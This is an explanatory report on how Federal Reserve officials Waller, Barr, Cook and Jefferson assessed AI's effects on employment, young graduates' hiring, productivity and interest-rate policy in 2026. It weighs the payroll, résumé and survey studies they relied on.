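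Other organizations may gain more from AI than the Fed has, because the Fed is cautious, has strict security rules, and does not always use the latest models. If AI can halve the time for a database project there, a less restricted company might do better. The figures are good evidence that AI saves a lot of time on some software work, but they provide almost no evidence about national productivity, and none about whether organizations that save time will employ fewer people.

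### The Citrini report

Investors were more worried about that last question. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, the Citrini post that alarmed them on February 23, is written as a memo from June 2028, after AI has succeeded and the economy has collapsed. In the memo, unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent (Lichtenberg 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

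In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI, which lets them replace more workers. People who have lost good salaries spend less and fall behind on their mortgages. Software companies default on their debts because customers can now build their own programs. Output still looks healthy in the statistics, but Citrini calls it "Ghost GDP" because the income goes to the owners of computing power and doesn't circulate among consumers.

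The post's opening describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction" (reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*). Kanchwala (2026) reported in *AI Set To Devastate White-Collar Jobs & Spark Economic Spiral* that the Dow Jones share index fell 822 points that Monday, and DePorre (2026) considered the post the main reason for the selling. The next day, its co-author Alap Shah proposed a tax on windfall gains from AI to cushion job losses, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026).

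At the Boston Fed's event, Waller called the threat to jobs "kind of an overstated thing" and said, "AI is a tool. It's not going to replace us as human beings," Curran reported. Derby quoted him as saying that he was "not a doom and gloomer" and that AI would not leave everyone working the drive-through window at McDonald's. Waller conceded that what AI means for workers may be unsettling, but he expected people to work out how to use it to improve their lives.

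This answers a more extreme claim than Citrini's, that AI will replace human beings in general. In Citrini's scenario, unemployment is 10.2 percent, so about nine in ten people in the labor force still have jobs. For unemployment to rise that far, AI would only have to let employers do the same work with fewer people, as tools often do. Waller may still be right that the scenario is overstated, but calling AI a tool doesn't show that he is.

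The trading firm Citadel Securities made a fuller case against Citrini. Its strategist Frank Flight pointed out that job postings for software engineers were up 11 percent in a year and that daily use of AI at work was fairly stable. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power, and if that computing power cost more than human labor for a task, employers would keep using people to do it.

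The job postings figure seems to conflict with Cook's statement that demand for coders had declined, but both can be true if postings were recovering from a much lower level. Figures from early 2026 are weak evidence about 2028, especially if AI keeps improving quickly.

Flight mainly argued that higher productivity lowers costs and raises incomes, which someone eventually spends or invests. He said Citrini's scenario would require workers' income to collapse completely and the owners of capital to spend nothing. Those conditions are too strict, because output falls 7 percent in Fornaro and Wolf's model even though workers still receive more than half of all income and owners still spend and invest. But the slump in that model depends on the central bank failing to support spending. A central bank with room to cut rates is therefore an imperfect brake on the spiral, which Citrini describes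 as having no natural brake.

Lichtenberg also discusses a less dramatic possibility, a repeat of the *Engels' pause*, the period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when Britain's output per person grew while wages stagnated. An economy can avoid the collapse Citrini describes and still bring workers little benefit for decades. Waller is confident that people will harness AI as a tool, but that leaves open how they will share the gains.

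### "Let the disruption occur"

Waller had given his reasons for optimism four months earlier in *Innovation at the Speed of AI* (2025), an October speech at a financial technology conference. He argued that people who expect machines to cause mass unemployment repeat Marx's mistake of treating capital and labor as substitutes, when the two are complements. A firm with more machines can produce more, and needs more workers to do it.

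As evidence, he compared 1950 with 2025. The US capital stock (the economy's machines, buildings and other equipment) was seven times as large in 2025 as in 1950, after adjusting for inflation. Unemployment was 4.4 percent in September 1950 and 4.3 percent in August 2025.

This is strong evidence that an economy can absorb an enormous amount of machinery without running out of jobs. Whether it carries over to AI depends on a distinction that Waller didn't make, between giving workers more machines and letting machines take over more of the tasks. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, where J is the share of tasks that machines do, the wage at full employment, adjusted for prices, is:

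wage = (1 − J) × output per worker

Suppose J stays at 0.40 while the number of machines per worker doubles. In a standard version of such a model, output per worker rises by about 32 percent (2 to the power of 0.4 is 1.32), and so does the wage. In this case, Waller is right that machines and labor are complements. But if J rises from 0.40 to 0.43, output per worker has to rise by about 5 percent to keep the wage the same. If it rises by less, the machines have made labor less valuable.

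Both things happened between 1950 and 2025, but new tasks for people also appeared, and the net effect on employment was positive. AI could have the same result, but that depends on how fast it takes over old tasks compared with how fast new ones appear, which the size of the capital stock doesn't determine.

The October speech was more cautious about the transition than Waller's remarks in February. He said that losses come before benefits, and that it is easier to predict which jobs will disappear than which will be created. When cars arrived, it was obvious that saddlemakers were in trouble, but few people foresaw that they could make car seats. American Banker's *Waller* reports that in the discussion afterwards he said AI's speed would make this gap more obvious than in the past, with losses appearing before any new jobs. This is close to the second step of Cook's argument.

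He also cited evidence that job losses had begun. A Stanford study found that, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen about 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, though Waller left out the age range. Retailers told him they were shrinking their call centers and IT departments, so far mostly by not replacing people who left. A New York Fed survey found very few layoffs due to AI but some cuts in hiring, and firms expected more of both.

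Waller concluded that policymakers "must let the disruption occur" and trust that the long-run benefits will exceed the short-run costs. He was mostly arguing against regulating AI early, as he thinks Europe tends to do, and in the same passage he called for helping workers and firms adjust.

The people AI harms in the short run are often not the people who benefit in the long run. A 58-year-old call center worker, for example, may never see the benefits. Waller acknowledged that AI would create winners and losers, but said little about what the winners might owe the losers. Someone could agree with everything he said about growth and still want much more help for displaced workers than he discussed.

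### Cash machines and phone cameras

In February, Waller supported his view with two analogies. Cash machines changed what bank tellers did but did not eliminate them. Camera phones did not eliminate professional photographers either. They made pictures cheaper, people took far more of them, and demand for high-quality work grew. He expected coding tools to do the same for software.

Both analogies depend on how much demand grows when something gets cheaper. If a cash machine lets a bank run a branch with a third fewer tellers, the bank needs 50 percent more branches to employ the same number. If AI halves the hours needed to write a program, people have to want twice as much software to keep every programmer busy. Demand sometimes grows that much, but for the developer's unit tests it would have to grow eightfold.

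The first cash machine in the US opened in 1969, and teller jobs kept growing for a long time afterward because banks kept opening branches, according to an older edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide to occupations. Then online and mobile banking gave customers less reason to visit a branch, so banks closed branches and eliminated teller jobs.

Forecasters were slow to see how far this would go. CUInsight, a site for credit unions, once used official figures to argue that claims that teller jobs were disappearing were exaggerated. Those figures are in the first row below, followed by figures from AARP and from the current guide of the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

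| Year | Teller jobs | Forecast at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 520,500 | About 480,000 in 2024 |
| 2020 | 432,500 | 359,400 in 2030 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | About 294,500 in 2035 |

More than a third of teller jobs disappeared in eleven years, and by 2025 there were already fewer tellers than in the earlier forecast for 2030. Job postings for tellers have fallen further, by almost two-thirds since 2010, according to Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*.

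Waller's statement about cash machines is true, but it leaves out the later effect of smartphones, which is the part of the story most relevant to AI. Cash machines took over one of the teller's tasks, and branches still needed people for the rest. Smartphones made much of the branch unnecessary. AI might have either effect. An assistant that drafts letters for a loan officer is like the cash machine, while a service that lets customers arrange a loan without a loan officer is like the smartphone. Waller said the biggest gains will come from rethinking workflows and roles, not from adding AI to existing processes. Those changes would also cause the largest job losses.

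The decline in teller jobs does not support Citrini either. It happened over many years, and national unemployment in 2025 was low. Most former tellers presumably found other work or retired. An occupation can shrink by a third without causing mass unemployment if it is small enough and other occupations are growing.

The camera analogy is harder to test because Waller gave no figures. People do take more photographs, and professional photographers still exist, but people take most of the extra pictures themselves for free. A market can grow enormously without the people who used to supply it sharing in the growth. In 2013 the *Chicago Sun-Times* laid off all its staff photographers and trained its reporters to take pictures with iPhones.

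### Fewer people at the Reserve Banks?

Waller returned to these questions in his April Brookings talk, where he called AI "a coming storm" that he believed would improve all organizations. Most of the talk was about running the Reserve Banks more cheaply. He proposed putting one leader in charge of each support function, such as IT or human resources, for all twelve banks. He then wanted to move much of that work to a few cheaper cities or outsource some of it. Some Reserve Banks might end up with fewer employees.

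The Fed was already cutting its workforce by about 10 percent over two years, under a plan Powell had started. Waller did not attribute these cuts to AI. He said that some areas could be cut by more than 10 percent, but that the Fed might use the freed-up money and staff to rewrite old software, some of which is written in languages that hardly anyone can still program in.

Waller repeated that AI was a tool and that he did not see it as a way to fire people. But he also said that if AI does much of the coding, "Maybe you don't need quite as many coders". In February he had expected coding tools to expand the market for software, as phones did for photographs. The two remarks are compatible, since the country could need more programmers while the Fed needs fewer. Still, the Fed has a backlog of old software and a budget that doesn't depend on sales, so one might expect programmers' jobs to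 be relatively safe there. His suggestion that even the Fed might want fewer programmers makes the optimistic comparison with photographs look less convincing.

The Fed's own check processing is a better precedent than the cash machine. Most Reserve Bank head offices and many branches once ran three shifts a day to process paper checks. After a change in the law in the early 2000s let banks exchange digital images of checks, that work disappeared, and the Reserve Banks closed check operations, cut staff and sold buildings. Waller told this story as an example of sensible modernization, which it was, but the technology also eliminated most of the jobs involved. Cheaper processing did not bring them back, because people were writing fewer checks anyway.

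### Did AI affect Waller's view of interest rates?

Waller explained his January vote for a rate cut in *Statement by Governor Christopher J. Waller* (2026), which does not mention AI. Employers had created almost no jobs in 2025, compared with about 1.9 million a year over the previous decade, and he had heard of layoffs planned for 2026. In his view, inflation was high only because of tariffs, and he expected their effect to pass. He wanted the policy rate closer to 3 percent, FOMC participants' median estimate of the neutral rate.

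The Taylor rule shows how much of this depended on tariffs. With r* at 1 percent, inflation at 3 percent and no slack, the rule gave a policy rate of 4.5 percent. Without the effect of tariffs, which Waller leaves out, inflation is about 2 percent and the rule gives 1 + 2 + 0 − 0 = 3 percent. That is about the rate he wanted, and the calculation doesn't involve AI. His worry about jobs was another reason to move soon.

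By February 23, January's better jobs report had made him less sure. In *Labor Market Data* (2026), he called the choice between a cut in March and a pause "close to a coin flip". If the February data confirmed the improvement, he might support holding rates. If the improvement vanished, he would want a quarter-point cut. He mentioned AI only as a theme of the conference and, indirectly, when he noted that data centers accounted for much of the growth in business investment.

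Waller still thought 2025 had been worse than it looked. He expected later revisions to show that employment had fallen, which had happened only twice since 1945 outside a recession. He accepted that lower immigration had reduced the number of new jobs the economy needed, but said that the labor force had still grown by 2.9 million, far more than the number of jobs had. This comparison is shaky because the two figures come from different surveys. If 2.9 million people had joined the labor force and only about 200,000 had found work, the unemployment rate would have risen by about 1.6 percentage points, but it rose by 0.3.

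Waller was also puzzled by an economy that was growing well without adding jobs. "I don't even know quite how to think about this," he said, as Rugaber (2026) reported in *Below zero*. AI is one obvious possible explanation, and Waller had suggested it before. While he was still a contender to succeed Powell, he told a meeting of chief executives that "AI is stalling hiring" and argued for lower rates in the same remarks, according to Briefly's summary of a *Fortune* report.

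If that summary is accurate, Waller's conclusion was nearly the opposite of Cook's. He saw weak hiring as a reason to cut interest rates even if AI was partly behind it, and he did not expect inflation to pick up again. But this is a brief remark in a secondhand account, and he did not repeat the argument in his January statement or his February speeches.

In April, the Brookings moderator said that Waller, in his latest speech, had tied interest rates mainly to energy prices and whether ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. By November, Waller wanted the Fed to raise rates, perhaps by half a point in December, because inflation was spreading, according to Inquisitr's *Christopher Waller says Fed needs January signal or half-point hike* (2026).

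## Michael Barr: three scenarios for jobs

Waller expected AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies. Barr also thought this likely, but he spent much more time on how AI might depart from that pattern. He spoke to business economists in New York on February 17, a week before Cook and Waller spoke, and gave the longest discussion of AI and jobs by a Fed official that month.

Barr thought the past might be a poor guide because AI models learn from examples, so they can do work that nobody knows how to reduce to rules. Older machines and software took over routine tasks with rules that people could write down. AI could take over many more tasks, especially if companies combine it with robots or vehicles. It may also spread faster than earlier technologies did, leaving workers less time to adapt.

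### Gradual adoption, a jobless boom or a stall

In Barr's gradual-adoption scenario, AI spreads much as electricity and the personal computer did, perhaps a bit faster. Productivity grows about as fast as in the late 1990s, or faster. Some occupations shrink and others appear, but slowly enough for students to choose different courses and for many workers to retrain. Real wages rise, though structural unemployment may also rise somewhat for a while.

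In Barr's "jobless boom" scenario, AI's abilities grow exponentially and companies adopt it extremely fast. AI agents, which pursue a goal with little supervision, replace many professional and service workers, while robots and self-driving vehicles replace workers in factories and transport. Start-ups designed around AI push out older firms. The remaining jobs are mostly in a few manual or highly skilled trades, or in services where customers want to deal with a person. Layoffs soar and unemployment is widespread. Later the labor force shrinks because many people are "essentially unemployable".

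That last stage would make the unemployment rate misleading. Suppose 43 people in a labor force of 1,000 are unemployed, a rate of 4.3 percent. If AI eliminates 100 jobs, the rate rises to 14.3 percent. If those 100 people eventually stop looking for work, they no longer count as part of the labor force, and the rate falls to 4.8 percent (43 out of 900), as it might in a recovery, even though none of the jobs have come back.

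AI progress could also stall because developers run out of training data, electricity or money. Barr cited an estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion of new debt over five years. After a stall, AI might resemble email or search engines, which are indispensable but not revolutionary. Its boost to productivity would be small and temporary, and the main danger would be to lenders and investors, not workers. Barr cited as precedents the American railroads, whose bankruptcies weakened banks before the Panic of 1893, and the fiber-optic networks that companies overbuilt around 2000.

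He noted a possible warning sign in company accounts. Firms have usually spread the cost of computer chips over three years, but some now spread the cost of AI chips over five or more. Spread over five years, a $30,000 chip reduces yearly profit by $6,000 instead of $10,000. If the chip is obsolete after three years, the company must still deduct the remaining $12,000 from its profit. But most of the big companies investing in AI are very profitable, unlike many firms in the dot-com boom.

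Barr did not say what a stall would do to unemployment. A financial bust would presumably raise it, since companies would invest less and people who had lost money would spend less. But most of that unemployment would be cyclical, and the Fed could respond with ordinary rate cuts, which would work better in this scenario than in the other two.

A stall for technical reasons looks less likely than it did in February. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of the length of the longest tasks that AI models succeed at half the time. That length has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. A shortage of money or electricity could still stop the boom.

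### Why Barr leaned toward gradual adoption

Two *Fortune* articles on the speech opened with opposite messages. Lichtenberg's *AI doomsday where many workers are ‘essentially unemployable’ is totally possible* (2026) led with the jobless boom. The next day, Gioino's *Fed governor lays out 3 AI scenarios* (2026) began by suggesting that AI could help job seekers. Barr gave no probabilities. He said the research so far was most consistent with gradual adoption, but added that this "doesn't necessarily rule out more extreme scenarios". His base case was a painful but relatively short disruption.

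His main reason was that AI had not yet had a substantial effect on total employment or unemployment. It might be hurting some groups, particularly young people starting out in certain fields, but gradual adoption would probably do that too. Companies were also still experimenting with AI, even though the share using generative AI had risen from 33 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025 in a McKinsey survey of mostly large firms.

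This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but we can't tell much from it about which path we are on, because a jobless boom would also start with small losses. If AI displaced 0.2 percent of workers in one year and the figure doubled every year, hardly anyone would notice for the first two years, but it would displace 6.4 percent in the sixth. The studies Barr cited are more useful for finding out whether AI has begun to replace workers at all, and through which channel.

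### Young workers in the payroll records

The best known of these studies is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which Waller had cited in October. It uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Its main sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that stayed with ADP from January 2021 to September 2025. The paper matches job titles to occupations, then sorts the occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

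In the most exposed occupations, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell 6 percent between late 2022 and September 2025, while employment of older workers rose 6 to 9 percent. Among software developers aged 22 to 25, the drop was nearly 20 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations within the same firm in the same month, so that a company cutting back on everyone would not distort the result. On that measure, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs had fallen 16 percent relative to those in the least exposed. These figures come from the latest version of the paper available when Barr spoke.

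In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June 2026 and switched to a simpler measure. Since November 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and risen about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall in July 2025 was 15 percent. The within-firm estimates, previously the headline result, proved sensitive to how the researchers processed the data.

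The gap opened because firms hired fewer people, not because they fired more of these young workers. Separations fell in both exposed and less exposed jobs, and base pay hardly diverged between the two groups.

The effect on total employment is small, which fits Barr's reading. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the more exposed occupations. If employment in that group had kept pace and nothing else had changed, the sample would have at most about 1.2 percent more jobs (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21). A loss this small can be serious for one generation of graduates but hard to see in the national unemployment rate.

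There are two reasons to doubt even the 19 percent, and the first is that education may explain part of it. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap for young workers is 18 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. Graduates may have struggled for another reason, such as lost learning during the pandemic. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, so the adjustment might also remove part of AI's real effect.

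ADP's clients are also not typical. They tend to be larger firms, and the study follows only those that survived. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ mostly in education, health care and public administration. So the finding looks solid for office industries, but the 19 percent figure isn't a reliable estimate for the whole country.

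### What firms do when they adopt AI

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) use LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements to examine whether the firms that hired fewer juniors were the ones using AI. A payroll study that compares occupations cannot show this. Their May 2026 revision covers 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, which is under 4 percent of the firms but about 16 percent of the jobs.

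The researchers compared how employment changed at adopters and at other firms. Before 2023, junior employment moved in parallel in the two groups. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was down about 9 percent relative to other firms. Senior employment at the adopters kept growing. The main cause of the junior decline was again slower hiring. Juniors who stayed became slightly more likely to be promoted.

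This seems to conflict with experiments in which AI assistants help the least experienced workers most, which Barr mentioned as a reason AI might reduce inequality. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest both can be true because AI takes over some junior tasks completely and makes juniors faster at the rest, so a firm needs fewer of them. Juniors would gain if they could take on senior tasks, but the job advertisements contain little sign of that. The tasks most exposed to AI disappeared from junior advertisements, and senior tasks did not replace them.

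But a gap between two groups of firms doesn't show the national effect. If the juniors whom adopters turned away found jobs at other firms, junior employment would fall in one group and rise in the other, and the gap would be large even though nobody was out of work. The timing is also suspicious, because hiring fell within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for roles they expected AI to take over. In that case, the decline could reverse if they overestimated AI. But Frank and colleagues describe an experiment in which evidence of AI's abilities changed employers' beliefs about automation but not their hiring plans.

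Barr drew his evidence for a gentler adjustment largely from *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used résumés to identify the AI applications each firm was building, and matched these to the tasks in each occupation. Because firms that adopt AI differ from others in many ways, they looked for a cause of adoption unrelated to a firm's prospects. Some firms had long recruited from universities that later happened to produce many AI specialists, which made adopting AI cheaper for them.

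In their results, AI's effect on an occupation depends on how exposure is spread across its tasks. A chatbot that can handle most of what a customer service agent does reduces the need for agents. Software that only files expense reports gives an employee more time for other work and may make the employee more valuable. When average exposure across an occupation's tasks was one standard deviation higher, its share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5 percent over five years. When exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, the share rose by about 7.5 percent. AI-adopting firms also grew faster and hired more people. With these effects combined, the most exposed high-paid occupations slightly increased their share of national employment.

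Barr cited this as evidence that AI was so far moving workers around within firms instead of putting them out of work. But the data run from 2010 to 2023, so they largely miss generative AI. The offset also depends on workers having tasks that AI can't do. If one system can do most of a job, as in Barr's jobless boom, employees have few tasks left to shift their time to. The study by Hampole and colleagues is therefore good evidence of how firms absorbed earlier, narrower AI, but weaker evidence of whether they will absorb AI agents in the same way.

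For a more current view, Barr used a New York Fed survey of employers in New York and northern New Jersey, *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025). The bank repeated the survey a year later in *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). Between the two surveys, the share of service firms using AI rose from 40 to 61 percent. The table shows what those firms said they had done because of AI in the previous six months.

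| Response to AI | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laid off workers | 1% | 4% |
| Hired fewer workers | 12% | 15% |
| Hired more workers | 11% | 13% |
| Retrained workers | Just over a third | Just over a third |

Layoffs were still rare in 2026, and fewer than firms had predicted in August 2025, when 13 percent expected to lay people off within six months. The numbers of firms hiring more and hiring fewer were nearly equal, but total hiring could still have fallen because the survey counts firms rather than jobs. A bank that cancels a graduate program with 500 places counts the same as an agency that hires one AI specialist. Most of the retraining helps people do their current jobs better, so it wouldn't be much use if AI later eliminated those jobs.

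### Other explanations for weak graduate hiring

Many economists think AI is getting the blame for something else. The Fed itself is one suspect. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet, two Google economists, point out that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022. The Fed began raising interest rates that March, and ChatGPT came out in November. By June 2023, almost half of the decline for young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened, yet the version of ChatGPT for large companies did not exist until that August. (Google sells AI, so its economists have an interest in the answer, but the dates are easy to check.)

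They also show how an ordinary hiring freeze can look like a cut aimed at young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for a year nobody joins and nobody loses a job. Everyone gets a year older, so there are no 22-year-olds left and the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Other age groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them. In the job advertisements Iscenko and Curto Millet studied, junior and senior openings fell roughly in parallel, as one would expect from a general freeze.

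Frank and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from unemployment insurance claims. The risk of claiming benefits in AI-exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release. It also tracked the Fed's policy rate. Once the researchers accounted for these occupations' greater sensitivity to interest rates, they found almost no additional change in risk associated with the period after ChatGPT's release.

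This conflicts with the payroll study less than it appears to. A graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so a collapse in entry-level hiring could leave the claims data unchanged. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes had, but the gap opened before ChatGPT's release, which makes AI less plausible as the original cause.

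But interest rates don't explain the later years well. The Fed stopped raising rates in 2023 and then cut them, and the gap for young workers kept widening until at least June 2026. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, their 18-point gap stayed the same. That adjustment is limited because it relies on how occupations responded before 2020 and mostly captures goods-producing industries. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used Census Bureau records that link workers to employers and found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell 12 percent in the most exposed industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Changes in monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline.

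Remote work may be a stronger rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, and managers may be reluctant to hire beginners who will have no colleagues beside them. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Considered separately, much higher exposure to AI and much higher exposure to remote work each predict a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler consider both together, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

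In the payroll data, however, adjusting for remote work narrows the gap only from 18 points to about 15. Young workers also fell behind in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and were absent where they mostly use it to improve their own work. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern. Nobody has fully explained why the two datasets give different results.

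*Class of 2026*, a paper from the Economic Policy Institute think tank, names the low rate of hiring across the economy as a major cause of young graduates' trouble. A slump in the technology industry alone could not explain much of it, because only about 10 percent of young graduates work in that industry.

Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom probably started the decline, and AI has probably helped prolong it. How much AI has contributed is very uncertain, and remote work could account for much of what researchers attribute to AI. None of the studies shows AI causing mass unemployment, so Barr's preference for the gradual scenario still looked reasonable in the autumn of 2026.

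### Is it structural or cyclical?

This argument over graduates matters for the Fed's decisions on interest rates. Lower rates should help if high rates stopped firms from hiring, but they may mostly raise prices if AI has removed the work.

Barr said that if AI permanently reduced demand for many kinds of jobs, unemployment could stay higher even in a healthy economy. Monetary policy can respond to a downturn, but "it cannot address the structural factors" behind long-run employment. Job creation, training and help finding work would have to come from elsewhere, and he called the record of such efforts "not encouraging". He also warned that officials may find it hard to tell structural from cyclical changes as they happen, partly because some parts of the labor market may be changing permanently while others are not.

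Barr did not say which data he would rely on. The table shows what economists would normally expect from four common indicators.

| Indicator | If spending is too weak | If workers don't match the jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | Scarce in most occupations | Plentiful, but the unemployed can't fill them |
| Wages | Growth slows almost everywhere | Growth stays strong where workers are scarce |
| Inflation | Tends to fall | Holds steady, and rises if the Fed adds to spending |
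| Length of joblessness | Falls when spending recovers | Stays long for certain groups after spending recovers |

AI could make all four harder to interpret. Vacancies could be low because AI is doing the work, but the count can also overstate how many workers employers want to hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling.

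Average wages can rise because the lowest-paid workers are missing from the average. Suppose a team has four experienced employees earning $100,000 and two juniors earning $60,000, for an average of about $86,700. If the juniors leave and the company doesn't replace them, the average rises 15 percent to $100,000, even though nobody got a raise. An official might mistake this for a sign of a worker shortage when young people can't find jobs. Following the same people over time helps, but employers are slow to change pay, and the ADP figures leave out bonuses and stock, which matter most in occupations exposed to AI.

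Inflation is a poor signal of slack when other forces are moving prices. Tariffs were raising prices in February 2026, so inflation near 3 percent did not rule out slack. Data centers could similarly push up electricity prices. Later, if AI makes production cheaper, inflation could fall while employment is healthy, and the Fed might wrongly conclude that there is slack.

Long spells of joblessness can be a sign of a structural problem, but they also occur when firms everywhere are reluctant to hire. Some of the people AI displaces would not be counted as long-term unemployed, because they would take a worse job or stop looking. A temporary slump can also do lasting damage, so a cyclical problem may become partly structural before officials are sure it is cyclical. Barr cited research showing that people who start their careers in a weak labor market can earn less for years.

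Watching what happens after the Fed changes interest rates is more informative. Young workers in exposed occupations fell further behind after the cuts of 2024 and 2025, which is evidence that their problem is at least partly structural. The evidence isn't conclusive, because rate cuts take time to work and remote work hasn't gone away. It also took more than three years of data after ChatGPT's release to get even this much evidence, while the Fed has to set rates about every six weeks.

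### Barr's verdict on interest rates

Barr concluded that the AI boom is "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". He accepted that lasting productivity gains would let wages and output grow faster without adding to inflation. But he thought the boom would raise the neutral rate, because companies would borrow to invest and households expecting higher pay would save less. In the short run, data centers competing for limited electricity could push prices up.

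Barr's conclusion fits gradual adoption best. In a jobless boom, most households would have little reason to expect higher pay. Spending could then be too weak, as in Fornaro and Wolf's model, and rate cuts might help. The case for cuts could be even stronger after a stall, though Barr was talking about a boom.

It also had little to do with what he wanted the Fed to do that month. Barr favored holding rates steady "for some time" because inflation was about 3 percent and the labor market seemed to be stabilizing. As long as the labor market held up, he wanted to see goods prices rising more slowly before considering another cut. He called the labor market delicately balanced and especially vulnerable to a shock.

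Barr said monetary policy "cannot" address structural unemployment, a firmer claim than Cook's that rate cuts "may not" relieve unemployment caused by AI. He was less certain than Cook that officials would recognize such unemployment. Cook thought the transition in the labor market had begun, while Barr said only that AI "may be starting" to hurt some groups.

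## Philip Jefferson on productivity and the neutral rate

Barr expected an AI boom to raise the neutral rate, r*. Eleven days earlier, at a February 6 Brookings Institution conference on how supply affects inflation, Vice Chair Philip Jefferson had explained why this might happen. He began with the pandemic-era surge in PCE inflation, which reached 7.2 percent in June 2022. Standard models that predict inflation from slack could not fully explain the surge, even when economists adjusted u* as conditions changed, because disrupted supply chains and labor markets had also pushed up prices. Faster productivity growth also changes supply, and Jefferson asked whether it would pull inflation down.

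### The pickup since 2020

Labor productivity in the business sector grew 2.2 percent a year from the start of 2020 to the third quarter of 2025, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. By the end of that period, an hour of work produced about 4 percent more than it would have at the old pace.

Jefferson thought some of the causes might be one-offs. Early in the pandemic, many firms that couldn't find enough workers turned to labor-saving technology. A restaurant that replaces its order pads with screens gets the productivity gain only once. Other causes looked more durable. Americans had been starting businesses at a high rate, disproportionately in high-tech industries, and new firms tend to use more efficient methods. Jefferson also expected tariffs to slow productivity growth and deregulation to speed it up, but it was too soon to see either effect.

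Jefferson said AI might already be having some early effects, though most economists expected the bulk of its gains to come later. The timing supports this, since ChatGPT did not exist during the first half of the period he described.

The more familiar official figures leave out farms. In January, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put nonfarm productivity growth since late 2019 at 2.0 percent a year. In March, it raised this to 2.2 percent, largely because it now estimated that people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 for the same output. This probably reflects the same check against tax records that removed about 400,000 jobs from the 2025 count. By September, with data through mid-2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the figure at 2.1 percent.

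That is also the average since 1947, so productivity growth had returned to normal by postwar standards. Jefferson compared recent growth with the period from 2007 to 2019, when it was unusually slow.

Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, was not convinced that a period of fast productivity growth had begun. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, a speech given in Iceland on May 28, Musalem (2026) cited a model in which productivity growth switches between fast and slow periods. Using this model, his staff estimated a 25 percent probability that the economy was in a fast period in early 2026. Labor productivity growth had slowed to an annual rate of 1.6 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and 0.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

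The 25 percent figure is a good reason not to assume a boom, but it's weaker evidence against one. Quarterly productivity figures are noisy, so a model like this would likely give a low probability even in the first year or two of a real boom.

### How much AI might add

Forecasts of AI's contribution usually concern *total factor productivity*, the part of output growth that increases in labor and capital don't explain. Barr cited a 2025 study by Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, who estimated that AI could add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year over the next decade. The top of that range would be comparable to the gains from information technology in the late 1990s.

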